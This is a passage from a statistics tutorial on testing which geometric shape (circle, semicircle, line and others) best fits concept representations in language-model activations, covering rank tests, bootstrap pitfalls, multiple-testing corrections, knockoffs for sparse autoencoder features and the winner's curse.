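The value of q grows with the number of candidates so that the family-wise error rate over all pairs stays at 5%. For seven candidates q is 2.949, so with seven models the critical difference is 2.949 × √(56/42) = 3.41.

| Circle compared with | Gap in average rank | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Semicircular | 1.29 | no |
| Log-semicircular | 2.43 | no |
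| Discrete circular | 2.71 | no |
| Linear | 3.57 | yes |
| Log-linear | 5.00 | yes |
| Cluster | 6.00 | yes |

So by this test the circle is significantly better than the line but not than the semicircle, even though it outscored the semicircle in every model. The test has this limit because the average ranks of two shapes that always come first and second differ by exactly 1, and with seven candidates the critical difference falls below 1 only with 82 or more blocks.

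Choosing the circle in advance as the candidate to compare with the rest helps a little. Demšar points out that this takes k − 1 tests instead of k(k − 1)/2, here 6 instead of 21. With fewer tests, the Bonferroni–Dunn test has a lower q of 2.638, which reduces the critical difference to 3.05. The circle still does not rank significantly better than the semicircle, log-semicircle or discrete circle.

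A critical difference diagram, which Demšar introduced, displays the results for all pairs. It places the candidates along an axis by average rank and draws a horizontal bar over each group whose members don't differ significantly. For the dates there are four overlapping bars:

- circle, semicircle, log-semicircle and discrete circle
- semicircle, log-semicircle, discrete circle and line
- log-semicircle, discrete circle, line and log-linear
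- discrete circle, line, log-linear and cluster

The semicircle shares one bar with the circle and another with the line, although the circle and the line differ significantly. Demšar says that the data are insufficient to place such a candidate, and calls it statistical nonsense to conclude that it is as good as both.

A single bar can also connect all the candidates in a diagram after a significant Friedman test. In Demšar's example, four versions of a decision-tree algorithm had average ranks of 1.96, 2.00, 2.89 and 3.14 on 14 datasets. The Iman–Davenport statistic was 3.69, above its critical value of 2.85. But the best and worst average ranks differed by 1.18, less than the critical difference of 1.25, so no pair differed significantly. At a significance level of 0.10 instead of 0.05, the critical difference fell to 1.12 and two versions significantly beat the worst one.

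Researchers should check average ranks against the raw scores before drawing a diagram. *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017) was published because a reader noticed that one method had a higher mean score than another but a lower rank score. The raw data confirmed the means, and the original team then found an error in their code for the Nemenyi test.

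### Related models as blocks

The Friedman test assumes that blocks are independent, but the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model are not. Developers usually make the instruction-tuned version by training the base version further, so if dates form a circle in both, the instruction-tuned version may have inherited the circle from the base version.

A cautious alternative is to average the scores within each family and rank the shapes once each for Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The circle still comes first in all three, but with three blocks the critical difference in mean rank is 5.20. The circle's gap to the line is now 3.33, and its gap to the log-linear shape, which is always sixth, is 5.00. The only significant difference that remains is between the circle and the cluster, which could not have won in three dimensions.

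The three-family analysis may be too strict, because training can change geometry. In the Tiblias data on twentieth-century events, different candidates win for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The effective number of blocks is therefore between three and seven, and nobody can calculate it from these scores alone.

### Fifty folds and five hundred resamples

Tiblias and colleagues instead took their blocks from cross-validation. They ran ten-fold cross-validation five times, then applied the Friedman and Nemenyi tests to the results. On most tasks, the best shape was not significantly better than the shapes ranked second to fourth. On durations, recurring events and time of day, this held only down to second or third place.

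They then drew 500 bootstrap resamples. For each one, they picked prompts at random with replacement, fitted the shapes to those prompts, and scored the shapes on the prompts left out. With 500 activations, a resample contains about 316 different prompts and leaves out about 184. They repeated the tests with these scores and found a single best shape on every task except the one with only two labels. They define a "preferential manifold" as a shape that has the best average score and differs significantly from every alternative, so most winners qualified only because of the bootstrap.

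The number of blocks explains much of the change. With seven shapes and 50 blocks, the critical difference is 1.27. A shape that came first in all 50 folds could not significantly beat one that came second in all 50, because their average ranks would differ by only 1. The bootstrap increased the number of blocks without adding prompts or models. With 500 blocks, the critical difference is 0.40. If each resample of each of the seven models counts as a block, there are 3,500 blocks and the critical difference is 0.15.

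More resamples can make nearly any difference significant, because the critical difference (CD) in average rank shrinks as the number of resamples grows. Suppose two shapes always take the first two places. If one ranks first in a share p of the resamples, the gap between their average ranks is 2p − 1, so p must be at least (1 + CD)/2 for the difference to be significant.

If two shapes are equally good, the test will still give a significant difference between them in about 60% of studies. They have the same score over all possible prompts, but the 500 prompts in the study will favour one of them by chance. If the first shape leads by z standard errors (negative if it trails), it wins about Φ(z) of the resamples, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Over many hypothetical studies, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 100%. With 500 resamples, the difference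 is significant whenever the share is above 70% or below 30%, which covers about 60% of the possible values.

| Resamples of the same prompts | Critical difference | Share one shape must win | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.27 | impossible | 0% |
| 500 | 0.40 | 70% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 0.13 | 56% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 0.04 | 52% | 96% |

These rates are approximate because they assume that the leads are normally distributed and that the bootstrap reproduces their spread correctly. But no plausible error in the approximation would bring 60% down to the nominal rate of 5%.

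The 500 draws all come from one fixed pool of activations, so taking more of them only makes the estimate for that pool more precise. This problem is easy to miss because the draws are independent of each other. Demšar warned against using resampling this way. Some versions of the Friedman test accept several observations per block, but they require those observations to be independent, and Demšar knew of no test that could account for overlapping training data. In Demšar's design, resampling produces one reliable score per dataset, and the sample size is the number of datasets.

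### What the resamples do establish

Tiblias and colleagues argue that the selection is robust to how the data are split because cross-validation and the bootstrap lead to the same top shapes. This is a reasonable claim about splits. If the circle consistently ranks first across 500 resamples, its rank does not depend on an unlucky division into folds or a handful of odd prompts.

Cross-validation and the bootstrap reuse the same activations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate experiments would be. They also agree more for tasks as a whole than for individual models. In the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, for example, cross-validation ranked the cluster shape first for twentieth-century events, but the bootstrap ranked the circle above it, by 0.879 to 0.804.

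A researcher can judge the uncertainty better by looking at how the lead varies across the same bootstrap resamples. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the circle led the discrete circle by 0.057 on dates. Suppose this lead had a standard deviation of 0.08 across resamples (an invented number). The circle would win about 76% of the resamples. If the two shapes always took the first two places, their average ranks would differ by 0.52, which is significant with 500 blocks. But a 95% interval for the lead would run from −0.10 to 0.21, which includes zero. Drawing more resamples would estimate this interval more accurately but wouldn't make it narrower.

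Part of the difficulty comes from trying to find a single best shape. Tiblias and colleagues say they used repetition and bootstrapping to increase the number of observations so that one shape would emerge as the leader. They also suggest using more discriminating scores, collecting larger and more varied datasets, running experiments that alter the activations, or dropping the assumption that each concept has only one best shape. The last suggestion is worth considering seriously when the semicircle and the discrete circle both score close to the circle.

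UKP Lab's package makes the problem easier to reproduce. It has a built-in Friedman and Nemenyi test, and its example runs five-fold cross-validation ten times on a single dataset. The user sets the number of repetitions. With seven shapes and one block per repetition, raising that number from 10 to 1,000 would reduce the critical difference from 2.85 to 0.28.

### How the other candidates affect a comparison

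Even with independent models as blocks, whether the circle significantly beats the semicircle in a test of average ranks depends on which other shapes are on the list. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili raised this objection in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) and recommended against using such tests for pairwise comparisons.

The date scores show the effect without any invented data. The scores of the circle and the semicircle are the same in every row, and only the other candidates change:

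| Candidates | Gap between circle and semicircle | Critical difference | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle and semicircle only | 1.00 | 0.74 | yes |
| With the line | 1.00 | 1.25 | no |
| With the discrete circle | 1.29 | 1.25 | yes |
| With the line and the discrete circle | 1.29 | 1.77 | no |
| All seven shapes | 1.29 | 3.41 | no |

Adding a candidate raises the critical difference, because the test covers more pairs and the ranks are spread over a wider range. It can also widen the gap in mean rank between the two shapes, if the new candidate sometimes scores between them. The line never does, so adding it only makes the test harder. The discrete circle scores between them in two of the seven models, which widens the gap by 2/7, just enough to make it significant.

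A researcher could exploit this by adding decoys. Suppose the original seven shapes are joined by six slightly distorted circles, which always score just below the true circle and above everything else. The semicircle's average rank falls from 2.29 to 8.29. Its gap from the circle becomes 7.29, which exceeds the critical difference of 6.90 for 13 candidates. The circle now beats the semicircle significantly, though neither shape's score has changed.

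The choice of candidates can also skew the ranks by accident. For example, someone mainly interested in loops may list a circle, a discrete circle, an ellipse and a circle with a ripple, but only one semicircle. The plan should therefore fix the candidate list before the scores are known and count near-duplicates as one candidate. García and Herrera's *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* describes more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs. But if a procedure starts from average ranks, its comparison of two shapes still depends on the rest of the list.

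### Comparing two shapes at a time

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili recommend tests that use only the scores of the two candidates being compared. The simplest is the sign test, which counts how often each candidate wins. The circle beats the semicircle on dates in all seven models, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.016, the same as for the circle against the line. As in that comparison, the p-value is valid only if the models are independent.

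The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes into account which wins are large. It ranks the differences by absolute size, then adds up the ranks of the positive and the negative ones. Twentieth-century events make a better example than dates, because the winner varies. These are the semicircle's leads over the circle:

| Model | Lead in −log S | Rank of absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.402 | 7 |
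| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.312 | 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.275 | 5 |
| gemma-2-2b-it | 0.255 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.252 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.206 | 2 |
| gemma-2-2b | −0.009 | 1 |

The negative ranks add up to 2 + 1 = 3 and the positive ones to 25. If both shapes were equally good, each rank would be as likely to be negative as positive, so all 2⁷ = 128 patterns of signs would be equally likely. The negative ranks add up to 3 or less in five of them: no negative ranks, only 1, only 2, only 3, or 1 and 2. The two-sided p-value is 2 × 5/128, or 0.078. The sign test, which uses only the count of five wins in seven, gives 0.45.

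So neither test finds a significant difference between the semicircle and the circle for these events, though the semicircle clearly wins in the diagram based on 500 resamples. The resamples establish quite precisely that the semicircle does better on average in these seven models, but they give no reason to expect the same in an eighth, particularly a base model, since the circle did better in two of the three base models.

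Small samples limit how small these p-values can be. With n pairs, the smallest possible two-sided value is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.063 for five pairs, 0.031 for six and 0.016 for seven. A researcher therefore needs at least six independent models to reach the 0.05 threshold with a two-sided test. Tiblias and colleagues report a p-value of 0.031 for durations and starting dates, using a one-sided test on five folds. A two-sided test on the same folds could not have reached 0.05.

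Unlike the Nemenyi test, pairwise tests do not correct for multiple comparisons. Seven shapes make 21 pairs, so anyone who runs all 21 tests has to apply a correction such as Holm's method.

### Allowing for shapes that are practically equal

None of these tests can show that two shapes are equally good. A nonsignificant result may mean that the shapes are close or that there were too few models to detect a difference. Bayesian versions of the sign and signed-rank tests give the probability that each shape is better and the probability that the two are practically equivalent.

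For the Bayesian sign test, a researcher chooses the smallest lead that matters. The example plan for dates sets this threshold at 0.2. The circle's leads over the semicircle are 0.069, 0.122, 0.124, 0.139, 0.150, 0.175 and 0.229. Only the last exceeds the threshold, so the circle has one win, the semicircle has none, and there are six practical ties. A simple prior adds one imaginary model to each outcome, which makes the counts 2 for the circle, 1 for the semicircle and 7 for practical ties. For a new model, the estimated probabilities are 20% for a meaningful lead by the circle, 10% for a meaningful lead by the semicircle and 70% for a practical tie. The probability that practical ties are the most common outcome among models in general is about 96%.

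The ordinary sign test on the same seven leads gave p = 0.016 in favour of the circle. Both results are correct, because the circle nearly always fits slightly better but rarely by as much as the researcher had decided would matter.

The Bayesian test also assumes independent models. Averaging the leads within each family leaves three practical ties and lowers the probability to 89%. The result depends on the threshold too. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 gives the circle six meaningful wins and one tie, so the researcher must choose the threshold before seeing the leads.

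### A significant rank that the scoring method can explain

Rank tests take the scores as given. If the scoring method favours one shape, it will do so in every model, and the test will treat this bias as perfect agreement between blocks.

A significant difference in rank can come mostly from a scoring advantage that one shape has over another regardless of the data, and time of day is a likely case. The circle ranks first and the line sixth in all seven models. This gap of 5 ranks is far above the critical difference of 3.41 and larger than the gap for dates. The circle scores 0.48 higher than the line on average, but it can be expected to score about 0.46 higher even when activations have no relation to the labels.

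With shuffled labels, the circle would probably beat the line in every model too, and the difference would be highly significant on the Nemenyi test. A researcher who has scored every shape on shuffled labels can subtract those scores from the real ones and rank the shapes by improvement. This correction is rough, since shapes that score low on shuffled labels have more room to improve, but it would at least stop a shape from winning on noise alone.

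### Concepts as blocks

For a claim about concepts in general, the blocks should be concepts instead of models. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) used concepts as blocks to compare 19 methods of pooling, or combining the activations of all tokens in a passage into a single vector. Each method's score was the AUROC of a linear classifier, which is the probability that the classifier rates a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it.

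The benchmark covers three models and 17 concepts, such as hedging, toxicity and academic tone. Agarwal excluded six concepts from the rank test because a nonlinear classifier did noticeably better on them, leaving 11. The critical difference was 8.07 ranks, and 77 pairs of methods differed significantly. Hierarchical pooling had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the common default of using only the last token.

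Ranking the methods on different concepts supports a general claim much better than 500 resamples of the same prompts, because the ranking on a new concept can really differ from the others. But the number of blocks is unclear. Agarwal reports an effective N of 12.1, which is more than the 11 concepts. The critical difference would be about 8.4 with 11 blocks, or 4.9 if each of the 33 combinations of concept and model were a separate block. The reported Friedman p-value of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ cannot come from 11 blocks and the usual chi-squared approximation. Even if the 19 methods had ranked identically on all 11 concepts, the p-value would be about 3 × 10⁻³², so the calculation must have used more blocks or another version of the test.

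A programming error made one of the 19 methods a duplicate of averaging all tokens. A duplicate can add up to one rank to the gap between a method above it and a method below it, and it also raises the critical difference. Agarwal kept the duplicate in the test but reports that it changes none of the significant pairs.

The choice of concepts has a larger effect on what the test measures. Agarwal identifies six concepts of medium difficulty where the pooling method matters in practice, but four of them were excluded. Of the 11 that remain, six are so easy that the best methods all score above 0.90, and three are so hard that every method is close to guessing. Agarwal acknowledges that sampling noise decides the winner on the hardest concepts, but a rank test still gives each of them as much weight as one where the methods clearly differ.

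## Correcting for many shapes, layers and concepts

The Nemenyi test corrects for the number of pairs of shapes being compared. But a researcher who reports a circle at layer 16 has usually looked at other layers, token positions and concepts too, and each of these was another opportunity for a chance result.

### Which tests belong in the family

A family is the set of tests that share one error rate. It should contain every test from which the reported result could have come, including those that the paper never mentions. Suppose each test asks whether a shape fits the activations at one layer better than it fits shuffled labels, and the model has 28 layers:

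| Claim | Tests in the family | Expected false positives at 0.05 if every null is true |
|---|---|---|
| Dates form a circle at layer 16, with both named in advance | 1 | 0.05 |
| Dates form a circle at some layer | 28 | 1.4 |
| Dates form one of seven shapes at some layer | 196 | 9.8 |
| The same, at any of three token positions | 588 | 29.4 |
| The same, for any of ten concepts | 5,880 | 294 |

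A researcher who searches for seven shapes at 28 layers should therefore expect about ten significant results even if the activations contain none of the shapes. This expected number is the same whether or not the tests are correlated. Correlation only changes how the false positives are spread across studies, so one study may get none and another may get sixty. If the strongest result is a circle at layer 16, the claim does not belong in the first row, even if the researcher writes "we tested for a circle at layer 16".

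Whether to treat the tests for ten concepts as one family or ten depends on which error rate is being controlled. If each concept has its own 5% family-wise error rate and the concepts are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. For the false discovery rate, however, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) point out in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* that controlling it separately in several families also controls it overall, as long as the families are large and do not consist entirely of true nulls. A survey that controls this rate can therefore correct each concept separately, but only if most of its concepts have some structure to find.

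### Four procedures

Let m be the number of tests and α the error rate the researcher will accept. All four procedures start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest.

| Procedure | Rule | Controls | Assumption about dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | reject every p-value up to α/m | family-wise error rate | none |
| Holm | compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on; stop at the first failure | family-wise error rate | none |
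| Benjamini–Hochberg | find the largest rank i whose p-value is at most iα/m; reject it and everything smaller | false discovery rate | independent tests, or a form of positive dependence |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | the same, with α divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m | false discovery rate | none |

Suppose a researcher tests whether each of seven concepts forms a circle at a layer chosen in advance, and gets these p-values:

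| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| 0.008 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 |
| 0.012 | 0.0071 | 0.0100 | 0.0214 |
| 0.021 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.0286 |
| 0.034 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 | 0.0357 |
| 0.041 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 | 0.0429 |
| 0.300 | 0.0071 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Rejections** | **1** | **2** | **6** |

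Holm's procedure stops at the p-value of 0.012, which is above its threshold of 0.0100. Benjamini–Hochberg starts from the largest p-value instead, and can reject a hypothesis whose p-value is above its own threshold. If the fifth p-value were 0.040 instead of 0.034, it would be above its threshold of 0.0357, but the procedure would still reject that hypothesis because the sixth p-value meets its threshold. Benjamini–Yekutieli divides α by 2.59 here and rejects only the first hypothesis. With 196 tests, it would divide α by 5.9.

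There is no good reason to use Bonferroni when Holm is available. Holm (1979) proved in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* that the stepwise version has the same guarantee, a probability of at most α of rejecting any true null. If k of the hypotheses are true nulls, the probability that any of their p-values is α/k or less is at most k × α/k = α. When the procedure first reaches a true null, at least k hypotheses remain, so the threshold is at most α/k. If all the true nulls have p-values above α/k, the procedure therefore stops without rejecting any of them. In an example with ten tests, two with moderate effects and four with very large ones, Bonferroni detects both moderate effects with probability 0.439 and Holm with probability 0.565.

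Benjamini–Hochberg assumes positive dependence, which means, roughly, that a high test statistic for one true null never makes high values elsewhere less likely. One-sided tests on normally distributed statistics satisfy this assumption if no true null is negatively correlated with any other test, which is plausible for "better than shuffled" tests at neighbouring layers. For two-sided tests, statisticians believed for about twenty years that the procedure controlled the false discovery rate under any correlation, until Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, published a counterexample found by GPT-5.6 Pro. In it, 96% of the hypotheses are true nulls whose test statistics are positively correlated with one hidden factor, while those of the real effects are negatively correlated with it. The false discovery rate exceeds 1.04% at a nominal level of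 1%, but an excess of that size would hardly matter in a survey of concepts.

### One headline shape or a survey of concepts

A paper whose main claim is that it found a circle needs to control the family-wise error rate, because a single false rejection could invalidate that claim. A survey that lists which of 200 concepts have a recognisable shape can tolerate a few wrong entries, particularly if further experiments will follow, so controlling the false discovery rate suits it better.

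The choice of correction can make a large difference even in a small family of tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe a trial with 18 outcomes that tested a drug for patients whose breast cancer had spread to the bones. The trial's abstract reported six results with p-values below 0.05, without correction. At the same level, a family-wise procedure keeps two of them and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four.

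It is a mistake to run a survey and then headline its most exciting result. Suppose a researcher tests seven unusual shapes. One has a p-value of 0.04, and the other six have p-values above 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg at the 5% level rejects nothing, because 0.04 is above 0.05/7 and the thresholds for the other ranks never exceed 0.05. Now the researcher adds 93 tests of well-known structures, all with p-values near zero. The unusual shape ranks 94th out of 100, where the threshold is 0.047, so it counts as a discovery. The survey's error rate is still fine, since one mistake among 94 discoveries is about 1%, but the evidence for the unusual shape has not changed.

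### The maximum-statistic test for correlated layers

Bonferroni and Holm are valid under any dependence because they prepare for the worst case, which makes them too strict when tests are near-duplicates. Layers 16 and 17 often hold almost the same activations, yet both procedures charge for them as two separate tests. Permutation methods associated with Westfall and Young measure the dependence instead. For seven shapes at 28 layers, the test works like this:

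1. Score all 196 combinations with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels across prompts once, and use this same shuffle for every shape and layer. Repeat the whole analysis, including cross-validation, to get 196 scores.
3. Do this for, say, 999 shuffles.
4. Express every score, real or shuffled, as a number of standard deviations above that combination's own shuffled average.
5. Record the largest of the 196 standardised scores in each shuffle.
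6. For each real score, count the shuffles whose maximum is at least as high, add one, and divide by 1,000.

Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the correlations between them. If two layers are nearly identical, they get nearly the same score in every shuffle, so the second hardly raises the maximum. Step 4 standardises the scores because shapes score differently on shuffled labels, with a circle at about 1.01 and a line at about 0.55. Without this step, the maximum would nearly always come from a circle, and the threshold would be unfairly high for a line.

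With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Combination | Standard deviations above shuffled average | Shuffles with a maximum at least as high | Maximum-statistic p-value | Bonferroni p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, layer 16 | 3.6 | 6 | 0.007 | 0.031 |
| Circle, layer 17 | 3.4 | 12 | 0.013 | 0.066 |
| Line, layer 16 | 2.7 | 118 | 0.119 | 0.68 |

The Bonferroni column multiplies ordinary normal p-values by 196. In this example the 196 tests behave like about 36 independent ones, which is why the circle at layer 17 passes the maximum-based correction but fails Bonferroni. A stepwise version of the maximum-based correction removes the combinations already rejected and recomputes the maximum over the rest, much as Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) proves that such stepwise procedures control the family-wise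 error rate if they meet a simple monotonicity condition.

The same method works for a search over periods. Suppose a researcher takes one coordinate of the activations for the numbers 0 to 99 and tries to fit waves with every period from 2 to 100. Each wave's power is measured on a scale where noise averages 1, so noise exceeds a power of x with probability about e^(−x). For a single period chosen in advance, the 5% threshold is 3.0. Bonferroni over 99 periods raises it to 7.6, which is too high because many of these waves are nearly the same. Periods of 90 and 91, for example, fit 1.11 and 1.10 cycles into the range, and 100 numbers are too few to distinguish them. The short periods are distinct, but the whole search amounts to perhaps 20 or 30 separate tests, with a threshold of 6.0 to 6.4. The researcher can find the right threshold without estimating the number of separate tests, by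 rerunning all 99 periods on each shuffle and recording the highest power.

### How many shuffles a correction needs

With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). The Bonferroni threshold for 196 tests is 0.05/196, or about 0.000255, so a result can be significant only if

$$\frac{1}{B+1} \le \frac{0.05}{196}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad B \ge 3{,}919.$$

With the usual 999 shuffles, the smallest possible corrected p-value is 196 × 0.001 = 0.196. No shape at any layer could pass, however well it fits, and a researcher might mistake this for evidence that there is no structure. Holm's procedure has the same problem because its first step applies the same correction. Benjamini–Hochberg can reject only if it rejects at least four combinations together, because the smallest possible uncorrected p-value, 0.001, is above the thresholds for the first three ranks.

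With ten-fold cross-validation, 3,919 shuffles of 196 combinations require about 7.7 million regressions. The maximum-statistic test compares each score with a single distribution of maxima, so its p-values need no further correction. In principle, 19 shuffles could give a p-value of 0.05, but the result would vary a lot between sets of shuffles. With 999 shuffles, the result is reasonably stable and the test needs about a quarter as many regressions.

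### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder features

Interpretability researchers often screen far more than 196 candidates. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of open problems, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) ask statisticians to develop multiple-testing methods for circuits because researchers screen thousands of neurons. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, had already tried a multiple-testing method on the features of a sparse autoencoder.

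The method, called model-X knockoffs, needs no p-values. For each feature, the researcher generates a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no information about the label beyond what the real features contain. A model then predicts the label from the features and their copies together. If a real feature is useless, its copy should do as well as the original, and which of the two gets the larger weight is a coin flip. With β for a feature's weight and β̃ for its copy's, the researcher computes

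$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

and selects the features with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1.$$

Since useless features land on either side of zero equally often, the number below −t estimates how many useless ones are above t. The limit of 0.1 is the target false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The autoencoder has 32,768 features at layer 3, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. The procedure selected 129 of them, with t = 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or less, since (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and (1 + 12)/129 would be too high.

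The guarantee depends on the copies being statistically interchangeable with the original features, which requires knowing the features' joint distribution. *False Discovery Rate Control via Bayesian Mirror Statistic* (2025) notes that researchers rarely know it. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution with matching correlations. But sparse features are zero most of the time, and one of the ten top-ranked features was active on only 5% of the sentences. A normally distributed copy of such a feature is almost never exactly zero, so it is easy to tell from the original even without the labels, and an irrelevant feature and its copy may not have equal chances of scoring higher. Enkhbayar's claim that the method does not assume normality is true of knockoffs in general but not of the ones used here.

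The study has smaller problems too. Enkhbayar generated the random copies with a single seed, so another draw might select a somewhat different list of features. The reported accuracy of 77.4% comes from the training data. Enkhbayar also concludes that the 75% of features not selected are noise or spurious correlations, which does not follow. Knockoffs test whether a feature adds information that the other 511 lack, so they can leave out two features that both track sentiment because each makes the other redundant. *Bayesian Mirror for False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) adds that strong correlations among features make the copies resemble the originals, which reduces the chance of detecting real effects.

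### A 10% rate does not describe one list

The false discovery rate is an average over hypothetical repetitions of a study, so it doesn't limit the share of false positives in any one list. Enkhbayar makes a common mistake in writing that researchers can now report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". Even with perfect knockoffs, that list could contain three false discoveries or forty.

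When features are correlated, the share of false discoveries in a single list can be much further from the average. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, simulated 10,000 datasets with correlated features and no real effects, and applied Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%. The procedure selected no features in over 95% of the datasets, but in some of the others it selected up to 20% of all features, all of them false discoveries. It still controlled the false discovery rate, because the share of false discoveries was 0% in nearly all datasets and 100% in the rest, which averages less than 5%. When they shuffled the labels in real measurements of about 65 metabolites, the worst lists contained about 85% of the features.

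Tests on neighbouring layers are unlikely to be independent. If chance produces a good circle at layer 14, it will probably produce one at layers 13 and 15 as well. Significant circles in ten neighbouring layers may therefore reflect a single chance result rather than ten separate confirmations.

Even weak correlation between tests can make the share of false discoveries vary more from one list of discoveries to the next. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 tests, 90% of them true nulls, with a nominal false discovery rate of 10%. False discoveries made up 9% of a list on average, both when the tests were independent and when their typical correlation was 0.1. But the correlation raised the standard deviation between lists from about 1 percentage point to 5.

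A researcher who wants to limit the share of false findings in one particular list needs a stricter level. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved a bound for two-sided tests whose true nulls are jointly normal, with any correlations. At nominal level q, the probability that at least a share x of the list is false is at most eq/x, where e is about 2.718. By this bound, being 95% sure that less than half of the list is false requires q = 0.05 × 0.5/2.718, or about 0.009. At q = 0.10, the bound allows up to a 54% chance that at least half of the list is false. The bound covers the worst case, so typical lists are better.

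### Tiny p-values do not rank hypotheses

Corrections matter less when a study has thousands of prompts, because almost every p-value is tiny. A correlation of 0.05 between a label and one coordinate of the activations explains 0.25% of the variance. Its p-value is 0.26 with 500 prompts but 0.0002 with 5,478, which is below the Bonferroni threshold for 196 tests.

The number 5,478 comes from Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, who trained small language models to play Tic-Tac-Toe and examined their activations for every legal board. They labelled the boards in several rival ways and tested how well each labelling separated the activations along the main axis of a two-dimensional projection. The F-statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. These are the values for layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B before training:

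| Labelling | F | Cramér's V | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Strategic situation | 82 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Symmetry class | 26 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Pattern of filled lines | 11 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

All five labellings were highly significant. Someone who had tested only the strategic situation could have concluded from its p-value that the model represents strategy. Permutation tests did not separate the hypotheses either. A classifier for whose turn it is had an AUROC of 1.00 and one for the strategic situation had 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50, but both had p = 0.001, the minimum for 999 shuffles. Nagar and Tan recognise this and base their argument on relative effect sizes.

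An F-statistic is hard to interpret as an effect size because it grows with the number of boards. With a and b for its two degrees of freedom, the share of variance that a labelling explains is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{aF}{aF + b}.$$

For the concept of whose turn it is, a is 1 and b is 5,476, so the share is 5,285/10,761, or 49%. For the stage of the game, which has three possible values, the share is 9%. After training, F is 316 for the turn and 2,330 for the stage, so the shares are 5% and 46%. Nagar and Tan conclude that training reorganised the layer around the stage of the game.

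The choice of effect size can change such a conclusion. The last two columns of the table measure how closely each labelling matches automatically found clusters, and they rank the labellings differently. The pattern of filled lines comes last by F and second by adjusted mutual information, which corrects for chance agreement. Nagar and Tan also repeated the comparison on the first principal component of the raw activations, without the projection. In that comparison, the turn's share fell from 15% to 6%, while the stage's share stayed near 20%. So the turn did become less prominent, but on this measure the stage already had the larger share before training, and that share did not grow.

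For shapes, a useful effect size to report alongside the corrected p-value is the lead in −log S, with an interval. If a report states that "the circle beats the line by 0.41 (0.30 to 0.53)", readers can compare the lead with the smallest difference that matters, such as the 0.2 in the example plan. A p-value below 10⁻⁶⁸ mostly reflects the large number of prompts in the study.

### Errors that survive any correction

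A correction covers only the tests that the researcher counts. If someone tries four prompt templates, keeps the one with the clearest ring and corrects only for the 196 tests run on it, the family has 784 tests, and the Bonferroni threshold should be 0.000064 instead of 0.000255. Choices made after looking at a plot are harder to count, which is one reason to fix them in advance.

Corrections also require each p-value to be valid. If a rank test treats resamples of the same prompts as independent blocks, a stricter correction would not fix it, because adding resamples can push the p-value below any threshold.

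The wrong null model can also produce false positives. In the search over periods, shuffling the labels removes all order from the activations, so a gentle bend from 0 to 99 could score higher than every shuffled version and be mistaken for a wave with a period of 100. Surrogate data that vary smoothly across the labels would be a fairer comparison.

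## Inference after the best shape has been picked

A shape can pass every correction for multiple tests and still have an inflated score. Researchers report it because it scored highest, and a shape is more likely to score highest when chance has raised its score.

### The winner's curse

Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse. If all seven shapes fit the dates equally well and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score exceeds its true value by about 1.35 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 0.09, roughly the spread of the circle's score across resamples in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the winner's −log S would on average be 0.12 too high and 0.05 above the runner-up's, even though neither shape is better. The circle's actual lead over the discrete circle in that model was 0.057.

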